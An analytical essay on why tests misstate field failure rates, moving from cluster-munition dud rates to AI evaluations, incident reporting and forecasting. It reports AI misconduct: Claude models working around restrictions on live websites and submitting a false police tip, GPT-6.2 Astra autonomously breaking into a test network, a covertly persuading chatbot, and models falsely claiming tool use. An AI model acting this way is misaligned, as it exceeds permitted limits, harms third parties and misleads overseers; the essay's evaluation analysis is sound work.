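In July 2023 the United States agreed to send Ukraine artillery shells that each release 72 bomblets. Inside Defense reported that Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's head of policy, put the bomblets' failure rate below 2.35%. He said the Pentagon had "high confidence" in the tests behind the figure but would not publish them because they were classified. He also declined to say how many shells the United States would send. The US export rule limits the failure rate to 1%, but the president waived that limit on national security grounds.

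*Cluster weapons U.S. is Sending Ukraine often fail to detonate* (Oman Observer, 2023) reports that the Pentagon had tested the shells five times between 1998 and 2020. It adds that the shells could fly farther than those the United States fired in the 1991 Gulf War but contained the same bomblets, and that the Pentagon's own statements indicated a failure rate of 14% or more for those bomblets. Two shells would leave about three duds at a 2.35% failure rate and about 20 at 14%.

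Kahl said that the worrying figures in the press came from older variants and from tests in the 1980s. That may explain part of the difference. The army study that gave 14% dates from 2000, but it could have relied on earlier tests.

Both figures could also be correct. The Diplomat's *Harvest of Duds* reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said officials were "carefully selecting" shells with a failure rate of no more than 2.35%. Failure rates can differ widely between production lots, as the GAO's figures for rocket bomblets showed, so an army that sends only its best lots may truthfully quote a rate well below its stock's average.

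However, some of the selected lots will have done well in their tests partly by luck. The shells had also aged. One shipment seen in Ukraine included shells made in 1995, which were three years old at the time of the first of the five tests and 28 when they reached the front.

The ground is another reason to doubt the figure. *Harvest of Duds* describes the US Army's test site in the Sonoran Desert as hard-packed soil with few trees, whereas much of the fighting in Ukraine takes place on farmland. Oleksii Reznikov, then Ukraine's defence minister, promised to use the shells only in fields, away from cities. This would have kept duds away from most civilians, but it also meant firing into soft, cultivated soil, where more bomblets fail.

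An outsider could judge the 2.35% figure much better with a one-page summary of the tests. The summary would need to give the number of shells and bomblets in each test, the age of the lots, the type of ground, and whether the testers counted every dud or only the armed ones. The Pentagon could probably release this without describing the fuze or the shell's effect on a target. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch called the lack of transparency "disappointing", and the critics are right about this whatever the true rate is.

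After three years of use, no clearance survey that gives a failure rate for these shells in Ukraine appears to have been published by December 2026. Such a survey would be harder than the one in Lebanon because many of the strikes are near an active front. Both sides have also fired cluster munitions, so searchers would have to separate American duds from Russian ones. Reznikov also promised that Ukraine would record where it used the shells. If it has, those records could eventually supply the count that was missing in Lebanon.

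Casualty figures cannot replace a survey. This year's *Cluster Munition Monitor*, an annual report by campaigners, lists at least 1,063 people killed or injured by cluster munitions worldwide in 2025, at least 927 of them in Ukraine (cited in Mines Action Canada, 2026). Attacks caused 946 of the casualties, and duds and other remnants caused 117. The number of people hurt by duds depends on how many bomblets failed, but also on how many people live nearby, whether they can return to their fields and whether anyone has warned them.

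In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions from Turkey, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). If each held 72 bomblets, firing 50,000 munitions would leave about 85,000 duds at a failure rate of 2.35% and about 504,000 at 14%. Ukraine's clearance teams would have to choose which estimate to plan for without seeing the evidence for either failure rate.

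### Why the 2008 treaty has no failure-rate limit

King and colleagues objected to the proposed exemption for submunitions with a failure rate below 1%, arguing that there would be "no way to accurately assess compliance". In practice, each government and manufacturer would have judged its own weapons.

By the last week of talks in Dublin, delegates were arguing mainly about design. The conference's *Summary Record of Eleventh Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) shows that Britain, which had wanted to keep the M85, warned of practical problems if each state decided for itself whether its systems were legal, and asked for precise, shared criteria.

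Article 2 of the treaty sets out such criteria. Apart from separate exceptions, such as munitions made exclusively for air defence, a munition with explosive submunitions is exempt from the ban only if it has all five features in the table, none of which is a failure rate.

| Feature the treaty requires | The M85 and its shell |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | 49 |
| Each weighs more than 4 kilograms | About 290 grams |
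| Each detects and engages a single target | Explodes wherever it lands |
| Electronic self-destruct mechanism | A burning delay, not electronic |
| Electronic self-deactivating feature | None |

An inspector with one shell, a set of scales and the technical drawings could check most of this in an afternoon, with no need to fire thousands of bomblets or agree on what ground to fire them at.

GICHD explains that a factory can test every critical circuit in an electronic fuze, but only samples of a mechanical one. Many electronic fuzes also run on a short-lived battery, so a dud soon loses the power it needs to explode as designed. The dud is still unsafe to handle, but it is less likely to go off if somebody disturbs it.

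Several delegations doubted that design features were enough. Slovakia noted that munitions with all of these features might still fail. Venezuela wanted hard evidence that such weapons would not be indiscriminate, and Austria proposed that states report on new weapons and their effects. These worries were reasonable, since according to GICHD, one American weapon with electronic sensors, first used in Iraq in 2003, left numerous unexploded warheads despite its self-destruct device.

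Limiting the number of submunitions provides some protection even if the fuzes are bad. A munition with nine submunitions can leave at most nine duds, while a rocket with 644, like those fired by the American MLRS launcher, leaves six or seven even if it meets the 1% limit exactly.

The difficulty of measuring a failure rate was probably only one reason the treaty has no failure-rate threshold. Many states wanted no exemption at all. The United States supported a 1% limit in separate talks on another agreement, which would also have allowed munitions with a single safeguard. Russia, China, India and Israel backed that agreement too, but fifty countries blocked it in November 2011, according to The Christian Century's *Humanitarian concerns stall cluster bomb accord*.

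### New shells with the same promise

Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty when its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. In its formal notice, it referred to "significant advancements" in cluster munitions since 2008 and to better safety and self-destruct mechanisms. Norwegian People's Aid, which quotes the notice, replied that no new cluster munition on the market or in development meaningfully changed the conclusions of the M85 study.

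Neither statement is based on a published field measurement of a new munition. The charity's long experience of clearance is a good reason to be sceptical of the technology, but the M85 result cannot show how often a different fuze will fail. Lithuania has more to prove because it is asking others to accept a weapon that most states have banned.

The most prominent new design is the XM1208, a 155 mm artillery shell with nine bomblets. Human Rights Watch's *US Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026) cites press reports that the Pentagon signed a deal worth at least $210 million to buy it from an Israeli state-owned manufacturer. Responsible Statecraft's *New US cluster bombs pose 'severe, foreseeable dangers'* reports that military contractors say failsafes keep the XM1208's failure rate below 1% in testing conditions. The Quincy Institute, which published the article, signed an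 open letter against the purchase.

The XM1208 has nine bomblets, which would satisfy the treaty's limit on numbers. But the US Army describes its purpose in a notice as attacking "imprecisely located enemies within an area", which does not sound like a weapon whose bomblets each pick out a single target. The treaty would therefore appear to ban it, whatever its failure rate. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, so the 1% claim still matters for them.

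Some evidence suggests that Israel has used the shell in Lebanon, although the *Monitor* could not confirm reports of Israeli cluster munition use there. Nobody has published a failure rate from the field. If clearance teams find strike sites, they will need more of them than they needed for the M85, because each new shell carries fewer bomblets. By the zero-failure rule, supporting a failure rate below 1% requires 299 bomblets without a dud, which would take seven M85 shells but 34 of the new ones. The teams would also have to choose sites from firing records, because relying on reported duds may have biased the results in Lebanon.

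### Most AI failures stay in the developer's logs

A chatbot's wrong answer, unlike a dud munition, may disappear when the user closes the window, and the user may never learn that it was wrong. Users who do notice often have no reason to report it, and no public body collects reports of ordinary mistakes.

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, gathers press accounts and other public reports of harm. It is useful for learning what kinds of failure occur. But journalists write about dramatic cases involving famous companies, and the database does not record the uses that went well, so a rise in entries could mean worse systems, more users or more reporters covering the subject.

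Developers are much better placed than outsiders to check the figure because they usually hold records of the system's conversations and actions. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used such records to compare their forecasts for a new model with its behaviour after release. An outsider could not have repeated the comparison. The audit of 13 providers found that outsiders often can't even tell which version of a model produced a given answer.

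The logs also have gaps. A record of medical advice does not show what the patient did next or what the illness turned out to be. Some business customers arrange for the provider not to keep their data. Developers must also recognise failures among millions of ordinary exchanges, usually using another AI system that makes mistakes too.

Customers can sometimes check the figure themselves. The Michigan researchers who tested Epic's sepsis warning had hospital records that showed which patients developed sepsis, including those the software had missed, and the total number of hospital stays. They were also free to publish their results, whereas some software licences have forbidden buyers to publish performance tests without the seller's consent.

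Privacy is the best argument against opening the logs to everyone, since people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and employers. An auditor could still draw a random sample inside the developer's own systems, remove names, mark the failures and publish only the totals. Readers would then learn the failure rate without seeing anyone's conversation. For this to work, the auditor would have to be able to choose the sample, and the developer could not have a veto over the result.

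### A false tip that took two months to report

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* covers incidents during tests and during the company's own use of Claude. In most of them, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

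In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

The police had the tip all along, but a false tip on its own does not show who or what wrote it. Anthropic had the records that could connect it to Claude, and took two months to detect and report it. This happened in internal runs, where the company controlled the setup and could examine everything the model did. If a customer's agent did the same thing, the customer might not check, and Anthropic might have fewer records to examine.

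The disclosure gives outsiders examples of failures that they probably would not have discovered otherwise. To calculate a failure rate, they would also need to know how many runs gave Claude access to the live web, how many of those runs Anthropic searched, and how often its search missed a known case. If a search finds only half of the incidents planted in a set of logs, it has probably found only about half of the real ones too.

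Anthropic published largely by its own choice and drew criticism for it. A developer that searched less thoroughly would have had less to disclose and might have looked safer. Comparing companies by the number of incidents they disclose would therefore penalize those that search most thoroughly.

### Driverless cars come closer to a public rate

Making the number of uses public makes a large difference, as shown by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

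A crash on a public road is hard to hide because other drivers, passengers, the police and insurers may all have a record of it. A 2021 federal order required companies to report crashes involving driverless cars to the road safety regulator, which publishes the reports. Waymo publishes its mileage and links the crashes it counts to the federal reports, so an outsider can calculate its crash rate.

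Outsiders can recompute the crash rate, but they cannot verify the mileage, which comes from Waymo. The company would have to be overstating its mileage more than fivefold for its 82% lower crash rate to reflect no real difference. That would be hard to conceal, because Waymo would have to invent so many cars and passengers.

The human crash rate is more open to dispute. Police records miss many minor crashes, so Waymo's researchers have raised the human figure to allow for them. If they assumed that a third of human injury crashes go unreported, removing that adjustment would shrink the 82% reduction to about 73%. Researchers must also compare driving in similar conditions, because a car that drives only in good weather on quiet streets should crash less than the average car. These choices could change the estimated advantage considerably, but they would have to be very wrong to eliminate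 it.

The same data are much weaker evidence about deaths. By Kalra and Paddock's benchmark, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was safer than human drivers, or about 435 million miles if there were one death. A crash rate also leaves out failures that hurt nobody, such as a car that stops in front of a fire engine.

Some of this could carry over to AI agents. A company could publish how many tasks its agents attempt each month, by type, and how many ended in an unauthorised purchase or a deleted file. Tasks are harder to define than miles are to measure, and many failures have no police report to confirm them. But even a rough count would let readers see whether ten incidents came from a thousand tasks or a billion.

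### What the law makes companies report

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this requirement a year later. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. Developers do not have to publish the reports or state how many times people used the model.

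The Act has broader rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to select job applicants. Providers must monitor these systems' performance throughout their life and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying most of them until as late as December 2027. Even without a delay, providers would have been reporting for only four months by now.

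California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow and covers, for instance, a model that escapes control and injures someone, or one that deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The false tip in Philadelphia would almost certainly not qualify. The state keeps individual reports confidential and is due to publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

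Medical device rules cover some AI products, such as software that reads scans. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries their devices may have caused, and about malfunctions likely to cause them if repeated, usually within 30 days. The FDA puts the reports in a public database but warns that nobody can use them to calculate how often a device fails, because many events go unreported and the database does not contain the number of uses. A general chatbot usually falls outside these rules, even when people ask it about their symptoms.

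| Rule in force in December 2026 | What companies must report | Who sees it | Count or rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Regulators | Count |
| California, frontier models | Critical safety incidents | State officials; public summaries due from 2027 | Count |
| US medical devices | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Regulators and the public | Count |
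| EU medical devices | Serious incidents, plus periodic safety reports for all but the lowest-risk devices | Mainly regulators and certifying bodies | Sometimes a rate |

The European rules for medical devices come closest to providing the data a check needs. A manufacturer's periodic safety report must include sales volume, an estimate of how many people use the device and, where practicable, how often they use it. Regulators can compare incidents with those figures and watch for an increase. The incident counts are still imperfect, because a doctor who follows a wrong reading from software may never find out that the software was at fault. Most of these reports stay with the manufacturer, the certifying body and the authorities, so a patient or an independent researcher usually cannot repeat the calculation.

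## When do tests make a system look worse or more dangerous than it is in use?

The M77 rocket bomblet did slightly worse in its harshest acceptance tests, which used deeply chilled rockets, than it did in the Gulf War, so those tests understated its reliability in use. The Norwegian trial of the M85 on flat gravel had the opposite effect.

Both results fit the rule that a test overstates whatever its conditions favour. It overstates reliability when the conditions favour success at the task and understates it when testers choose hard or hostile cases.

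The rule also covers tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make a virus. In these tests, success means performing a task that most people don't want the system to perform, so easy test conditions exaggerate the danger for the same reason that testing on gravel exaggerated the M85's reliability.

### Prompts chosen because they cause failures

Many safety tests use prompts that have already drawn harmful answers from some model. Testers have good reason to choose them, since a test made of ordinary requests would probably miss a rare failure.

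Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 200 of the 1,000 prompts in such a suite, a failure rate of 20%. Customers send it a million requests a day, of which 500 resemble the prompts in the suite. If the model fails on 20% of those 500 and on none of the rest, it gives 100 harmful answers a day, a failure rate in use of one in 10,000.

The two rates differ by a factor of 2,000, but both are correct. By the formula for a mixture of conditions, the rate in use depends on how often customers send such requests, which the test suite doesn't measure. The table applies the same 20% to different users.

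| Who is using the model | Requests that resemble the suite | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | 1 in 2,000 | 0.01% |
| Customers who often test its limits | 1 in 50 | 0.4% |
| Someone trying to extract harmful answers | All | 20% |

The suite greatly understates the model's reliability for ordinary customers. It may overstate reliability against a determined attacker, who can keep looking for a prompt that works, as four people did when Anthropic invited the public to break its filters. A developer can therefore dismiss a 20% result as artificial for most customers, but not for the attackers the suite is meant to represent.

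Test suites built from an old model's failures can also exaggerate progress. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 2% of ordinary prompts, with half of those failures in common. The old model will fail on every prompt in the suite and the new one on half, so the new model will look twice as safe even though customers would see the same failure rate. OpenAI's researchers have also criticised handpicked prompts as a guide to behaviour in use.

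### Biology questions and laboratory work

By 2025, language models were outperforming experts on written tests about planning and troubleshooting biology experiments, which raised fears that AI could help beginners make dangerous viruses. But experts had written the test questions in technical language, and a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience in a real laboratory, giving them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

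The participants worked alone on tasks that model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial was too small to show that AI made no difference. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55% without it), although chance could explain the difference. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

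The trial is much better evidence about how many beginners would succeed with AI. Subject experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting had predicted that 27% would finish with AI and 12% without it. In the group with AI, 5.2% finished, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 2% to 13%, so luck cannot account for the gap from the forecast. The interval for the group without AI, about 3% to 15%, includes the 12% forecast, so the forecasters were wrong mainly about the people who had AI.

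Judging from the transcripts, one reason is that the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners were poorly equipped to catch these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video shows how to do the physical steps.

The researchers supplied the equipment and materials and simplified some of the work, which would make success more common than in a real attempt. But they also ended the study after eight weeks and barred participants from asking other people for help or studying between sessions, limits that a determined person would not face outside the laboratory.

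The trial also used models that are now old. Participants started in June 2025 with systems such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in August, when the trial was more than half over. The result shows that written tests were a poor guide to what beginners could do with the models of that time. It does not cover trained biologists, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced AI.

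### A network with nobody defending it

Evaluators measure a model's hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that the model tries to break into. The hardest one AISI has built, Zero Energy, imitates a well-secured company. Designers planted a weakness in earlier ranges for models to find, but planted none in Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months building it with a security firm and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

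GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network on all 12 attempts without human help. Its median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. By the zero-failure rule, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts rule out a success rate below about 78% on this network.

Several conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, and cautions in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) that the results therefore do not reflect how the models perform in public use.

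A security team could have greatly lowered the success rate, though nobody has measured by how much. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps, and each step has a 5% chance of raising an alarm that leads defenders to shut the attacker out. About 21% of attacks (0.95^30) would succeed. With a 1% chance per step, about 74% would.

The outcome would therefore depend heavily on how well the model can hide, and an undefended network hardly tests that. The security company Irregular included separate tasks for this skill in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, its evaluation of the slightly older model. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 short tasks in that part of the evaluation at least once. But those tasks also covered network attacks and finding software flaws, so the total does not show how reliably the model can hide.

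Even at a lower success rate, the danger would not be small. At the median cost, 100 attempts would total about $17,000, and a 21% success rate would mean 21 break-ins. Attackers need only a few successes and can choose among many companies, each of which must stop every attack on its own network.

An overstatement can also go out of date quickly. In April 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks that each tested a single skill. It completed a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network in only three of ten attempts, so the single-skill tasks overstated its ability to carry out a whole attack. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was reliably completing attacks on a much better protected network. Unlike the biology trial, this test used a model that was about to be released, so the model's age is no reason to discount the result.

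Tests can understate hacking ability too. Evaluators usually limit how much computing power an agent may use, and AISI has found that agents solve harder tasks when it raises the limit. A criminal group with a large budget might therefore get more out of a model than a test with a low limit would show.

### Persuasion when nobody has to listen

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers assign people to read or discuss a political argument. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two such experiments, with 19,145 people and seven leading models. The models changed opinions more than standard campaign advertisements did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compares models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The models shifted people's views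 by about 5 points more than the humans did, according to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026).

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), which Kalla also co-wrote, distinguishes between receiving a message and accepting it. Persuading someone in ordinary life requires both. An experiment that assigns people to a conversation guarantees that they receive the message, so it measures only whether they accept it.

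Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, removed that guarantee. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

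A powerful argument can have a small average effect if few people choose to hear it. For example, if an open conversation moves people by 21 points but only one person in 20 would choose to have it, the average shift across everyone is about 1 point. This doesn't explain the experiment's result, because the covert chatbot differed in two ways at once. The policy may seldom have come up, or hidden arguments may persuade less than open ones, and comparing 1 point with 21 cannot separate those causes.

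The 1-point figure is also imprecise. The researchers measured a covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations. If the three groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 0.09, although adjusting for people's earlier opinions would reduce it. The true effect could be zero or a few points, but it is very unlikely to be close to the 0.36 standard deviations of the open conversation.

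The experiment concerned one economic policy. It lasted eight weeks and its results appeared on 26 November, so it began before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. People might be easier to persuade on a subject they know less about, or by a chatbot that brings up the subject unprompted. Even a 1-point shift could decide a close vote if it affected enough people.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli goes further and argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world. The lack of evidence is weaker support than the experiment, because a successful covert campaign might leave few traces.

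### How to read the direction from the design

A reader can often predict whether a test's result is too high or too low without seeing any data from real use. The reader first identifies what the test counts, such as correct answers, harmful answers or successful attacks, and then asks whether each difference between the test and real use would make that outcome more or less common.

| Feature of the test | What it makes more common | Likely error |
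|---|---|---|
| Clear inputs and ideal surroundings | Success at the task | Reliability looks too high |
| Prompts that made earlier models fail | Failure | Reliability looks too low for ordinary users |
| Written questions in place of practical work | Success at the task | Danger looks too high |
| No defenders, or safeguards switched off | Successful attacks | Danger looks too high |
| People assigned to a conversation | Changes of opinion | Danger looks too high |
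| A tight limit on time or computing power | Failure at the task | Ability and danger look too low |

Whether a test makes a system look worse or more dangerous than it is depends on who uses the system. Testing GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards switched off, for instance, exaggerates what an ordinary subscriber could do with it, but not what someone could do after stealing a copy and removing the safeguards.

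When some features of a test make a system look more dangerous than it is and others make it look less dangerous, as in the biology trial, evaluators can't tell from the design alone which effect is larger. They can find out by changing one feature at a time. If AISI reran Zero Energy with a security team on duty and everything else the same, the difference in break-ins would show how much the lack of defenders had affected the original result.

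## Can tests before release be made to predict failures in use?

The easiest way to improve a forecast is to recalculate it from tests the developer has already run. Other methods make the tests more like real use, but they take longer or expose people to the failures the developer is looking for.

### Reweighting by condition

Testers who recorded the conditions of each run can predict failures in use by weighting the results from each condition by its expected share of use. The US National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of why military equipment proves unreliable, gives the example of a vehicle that spends 10% of its testing on rough ground but will spend 80% of its missions there.

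If this vehicle fails on 1% of smooth runs and 6% of rough ones, the test average is 1.5%, and reweighting the results to match the missions raises it to 5%. The 5% figure depends heavily on the few rough runs. With six failures in 100 of them, the 95% Wilson interval for rough ground is about 2.8% to 12.5%, so the forecast could range from about 2.4% to 10.2%.

A condition that nobody tested is harder to account for. Suppose 20% of missions are on smooth ground, 70% on rough ground and 10% in deep snow, which the testers never tried. The tested conditions contribute 4.4 percentage points to the predicted failure rate (0.2 × 1% + 0.7 × 6%), and the rest depends on the failure rate assumed for snow.

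| Assumption about snow | Failure rate in snow | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 4.4% to 14.4% |
| At least as bad as rough ground | 6% to 100% | 5.0% to 14.4% |
| Between one and five times as bad as rough ground | 6% to 30% | 5.0% to 7.4% |

Without any assumption about how a model performs on untested uses, the range of possible failure rates in the field is as wide as the untested share of use. If tests didn't cover 30% of what customers do with a new AI model, the range is 30 percentage points wide, however many tests the developer ran on the other 70%.

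Reweighting also assumes that a system fails as often in a given condition in use as it did in the test. Paul Ellner, an army reliability analyst, told the Council about a vehicle for which this assumption was false. In the development test, the contractor's technicians operated the vehicle while it stood still on external power, and its turret accounted for 8% of the failure rate. Reweighting for the expected use raised the turret's share to 23.9%. When soldiers drove the vehicle on its own power, the turret's share was 60.4%.

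The ratio of turret failures to failures in the rest of the vehicle was more than 17 times as high in the soldiers' test as in the development test. Reweighting had predicted less than a fourfold increase. It could not include the effect of driving, because the vehicle had never moved. Similarly, no weighting of the two firing charges in the Norwegian M85 trial could give a failure rate above 1.47%.

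### Correcting for past gaps

A developer with records of earlier releases can use the gap between test and field failure rates to predict how often a new one will fail in use. Suppose four earlier releases failed 3, 4, 5 and 8 times as often in the field as in tests, and a new release fails 1% of the time in tests. Applying the earlier ratios gives a forecast of 3% to 8% in the field. If the new release is no different in kind from the others, this forecast has only a 60% chance of being right, because there is a one in five chance that the new ratio will be the highest of the five and the same chance that it will be the lowest.

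Assuming that the logarithms of the ratios follow a bell curve gives a wider range. Their mean is 1.54 and their standard deviation is 0.41, so the typical ratio is about 4.7. With only four releases, the 95% range for the next logarithm is 1.54 ± 3.18 × 0.41 × √1.25, which gives a field failure rate between about 1.1% and 20%. The 80% range is about 2.2% to 10%. The 1% is therefore very probably too low, but the record doesn't allow a precise estimate of how far it is from the field rate.

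Repairs by the developers can change the ratio of the field failure rate to the test failure rate, so that past ratios no longer predict field failures. For example, a system might have some faults that cause failures in 1% of uses and show up in tests, and others that cause failures in 3% of uses and show up only in the field. Its field rate is then 4%, four times its test rate. If the developers fix nine-tenths of the faults they can see, the test rate falls to 0.1% and the field rate to 3.1%, but the old ratio would predict a field rate of only 0.4%. A ratio that rises with each release, such as from 3 to 4, 5 and then 8, may be a sign of this.

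The National Research Council recognises that design changes make such corrections difficult, and concludes that only comparisons with field results can show whether the corrections work. Williams and colleagues made such a comparison at OpenAI. For nine kinds of forbidden content, they related three earlier models' results on deliberately difficult prompts to how often the content appeared in real use. They then used that relationship to predict the rates for GPT-5.4.

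Seven of the nine predictions were within a factor of about two. The prediction for help with non-violent wrongdoing was about 16 times too low, and the one for extremist content was more than 30 times too low. In both cases, GPT-5.4's measured failure rate on the difficult prompts was 0.0%, and multiplying by a correction factor doesn't help when a test finds no failures.

Based on past gaps between test and field results, Ellner recommended setting a stricter target for the test than for the field. If the failure rate in use is typically 4.7 times the rate in tests, a developer who wants a 1% failure rate in use should aim for about 0.2% in tests, and would need about 1,500 tests without a failure to demonstrate it. But he warned that even a perfect score means little if the test cannot produce the failures that occur in use.

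### Operational testing

In an operational test, ordinary users operate the finished product in conditions as close to real use as the testers can manage. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees these tests, calls this principle "Test the Way We Fight". According to its *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025), realistic conditions routinely reveal new ways for a system to fail.

The Council compared development and operational tests of 44 Army systems from 1995 to 2004 and found that reliability tended to be considerably lower in the operational tests. The two tests of each system used the same measure and took place fairly close together, so ageing probably explains little of the difference. It more likely arose because development tests used highly trained operators, had no enemy, followed a script the operators often knew, and replaced some functions with computer models.

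Operational tests have limits too. They are too short to reveal wear or ageing. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) also acknowledges that testing every combat scenario live is not feasible. DOT&E could test the F-35 fighter adequately only with a simulator, because no outdoor range could reproduce enough enemy threats at once. Simulators can introduce errors, so DOT&E wants testers to keep checking them against physical tests.

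A realistic test also prevents failures only if officials act on the result. Fries, Cherry and colleagues (2015) report in *Summary of the National Research Council Report on "Reliability Growth"* that half of the 52 major systems DOT&E described to Congress between 2006 and 2011 fell short on reliability. They add that urgency often leads the military to field equipment that has not shown adequate reliability.

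In 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut nearly 100 civilian posts from the office that does this work, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

For munitions, Kenneth Israel's task force wanted varied tests that included old stock. The US export rule seems to require the same variety, because its 1% limit applies across all intended environments. Sparrow, Tretiak and colleagues wrote *Testing to Ensure Compliance with 1% Unexploded Ordnance (UXO) Limitations* (2014) for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon. The paper adapts earlier methods of munitions testing to this rule, since official guidance calls for a test plan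 tailored to establish compliance "with reasonable confidence".

Whether a bomblet design complies can depend on whether the limit applies to its average failure rate or to its rate on each kind of ground. A design that failed 4% of the time in mud and never on four other kinds of ground would average 0.8% and comply with a limit on the average. A limit for each kind of ground would exclude it, but a small test could also exclude good designs. A design with a true failure rate of 0.3% everywhere has only about a 1% chance of getting through 299 firings on each of five kinds of ground without a dud.

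Larger tests solve that problem, and Norway fired enough bomblets in 2006 for one. If its 9,408 bomblets had been divided equally among five kinds of ground, each would have received about 1,880, and the test could have allowed up to 11 duds on each at 95% confidence. If duds occur independently, the bomblet with a 0.3% dud rate would pass on all five about 94% of the time. A bomblet that failed in mud as often as the M85 did at the Lebanese sites would leave about 200 duds there, far above the limit of 11. Finding them all would be harder than firing enough bomblets, as King and colleagues pointed out.

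### Replaying real conversations

AI developers can test a new model before release by putting it in situations that real users have already created. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply.

Another model graded each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing facts or claiming to be working in the background. The share of replies with a given fault served as the forecast of how often it would occur in real use. After release, the researchers graded real conversations the same way and compared the rates. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

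The table shows six of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
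| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, that would mean a forecast of about 15 or 7. When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven using the difficult prompts.

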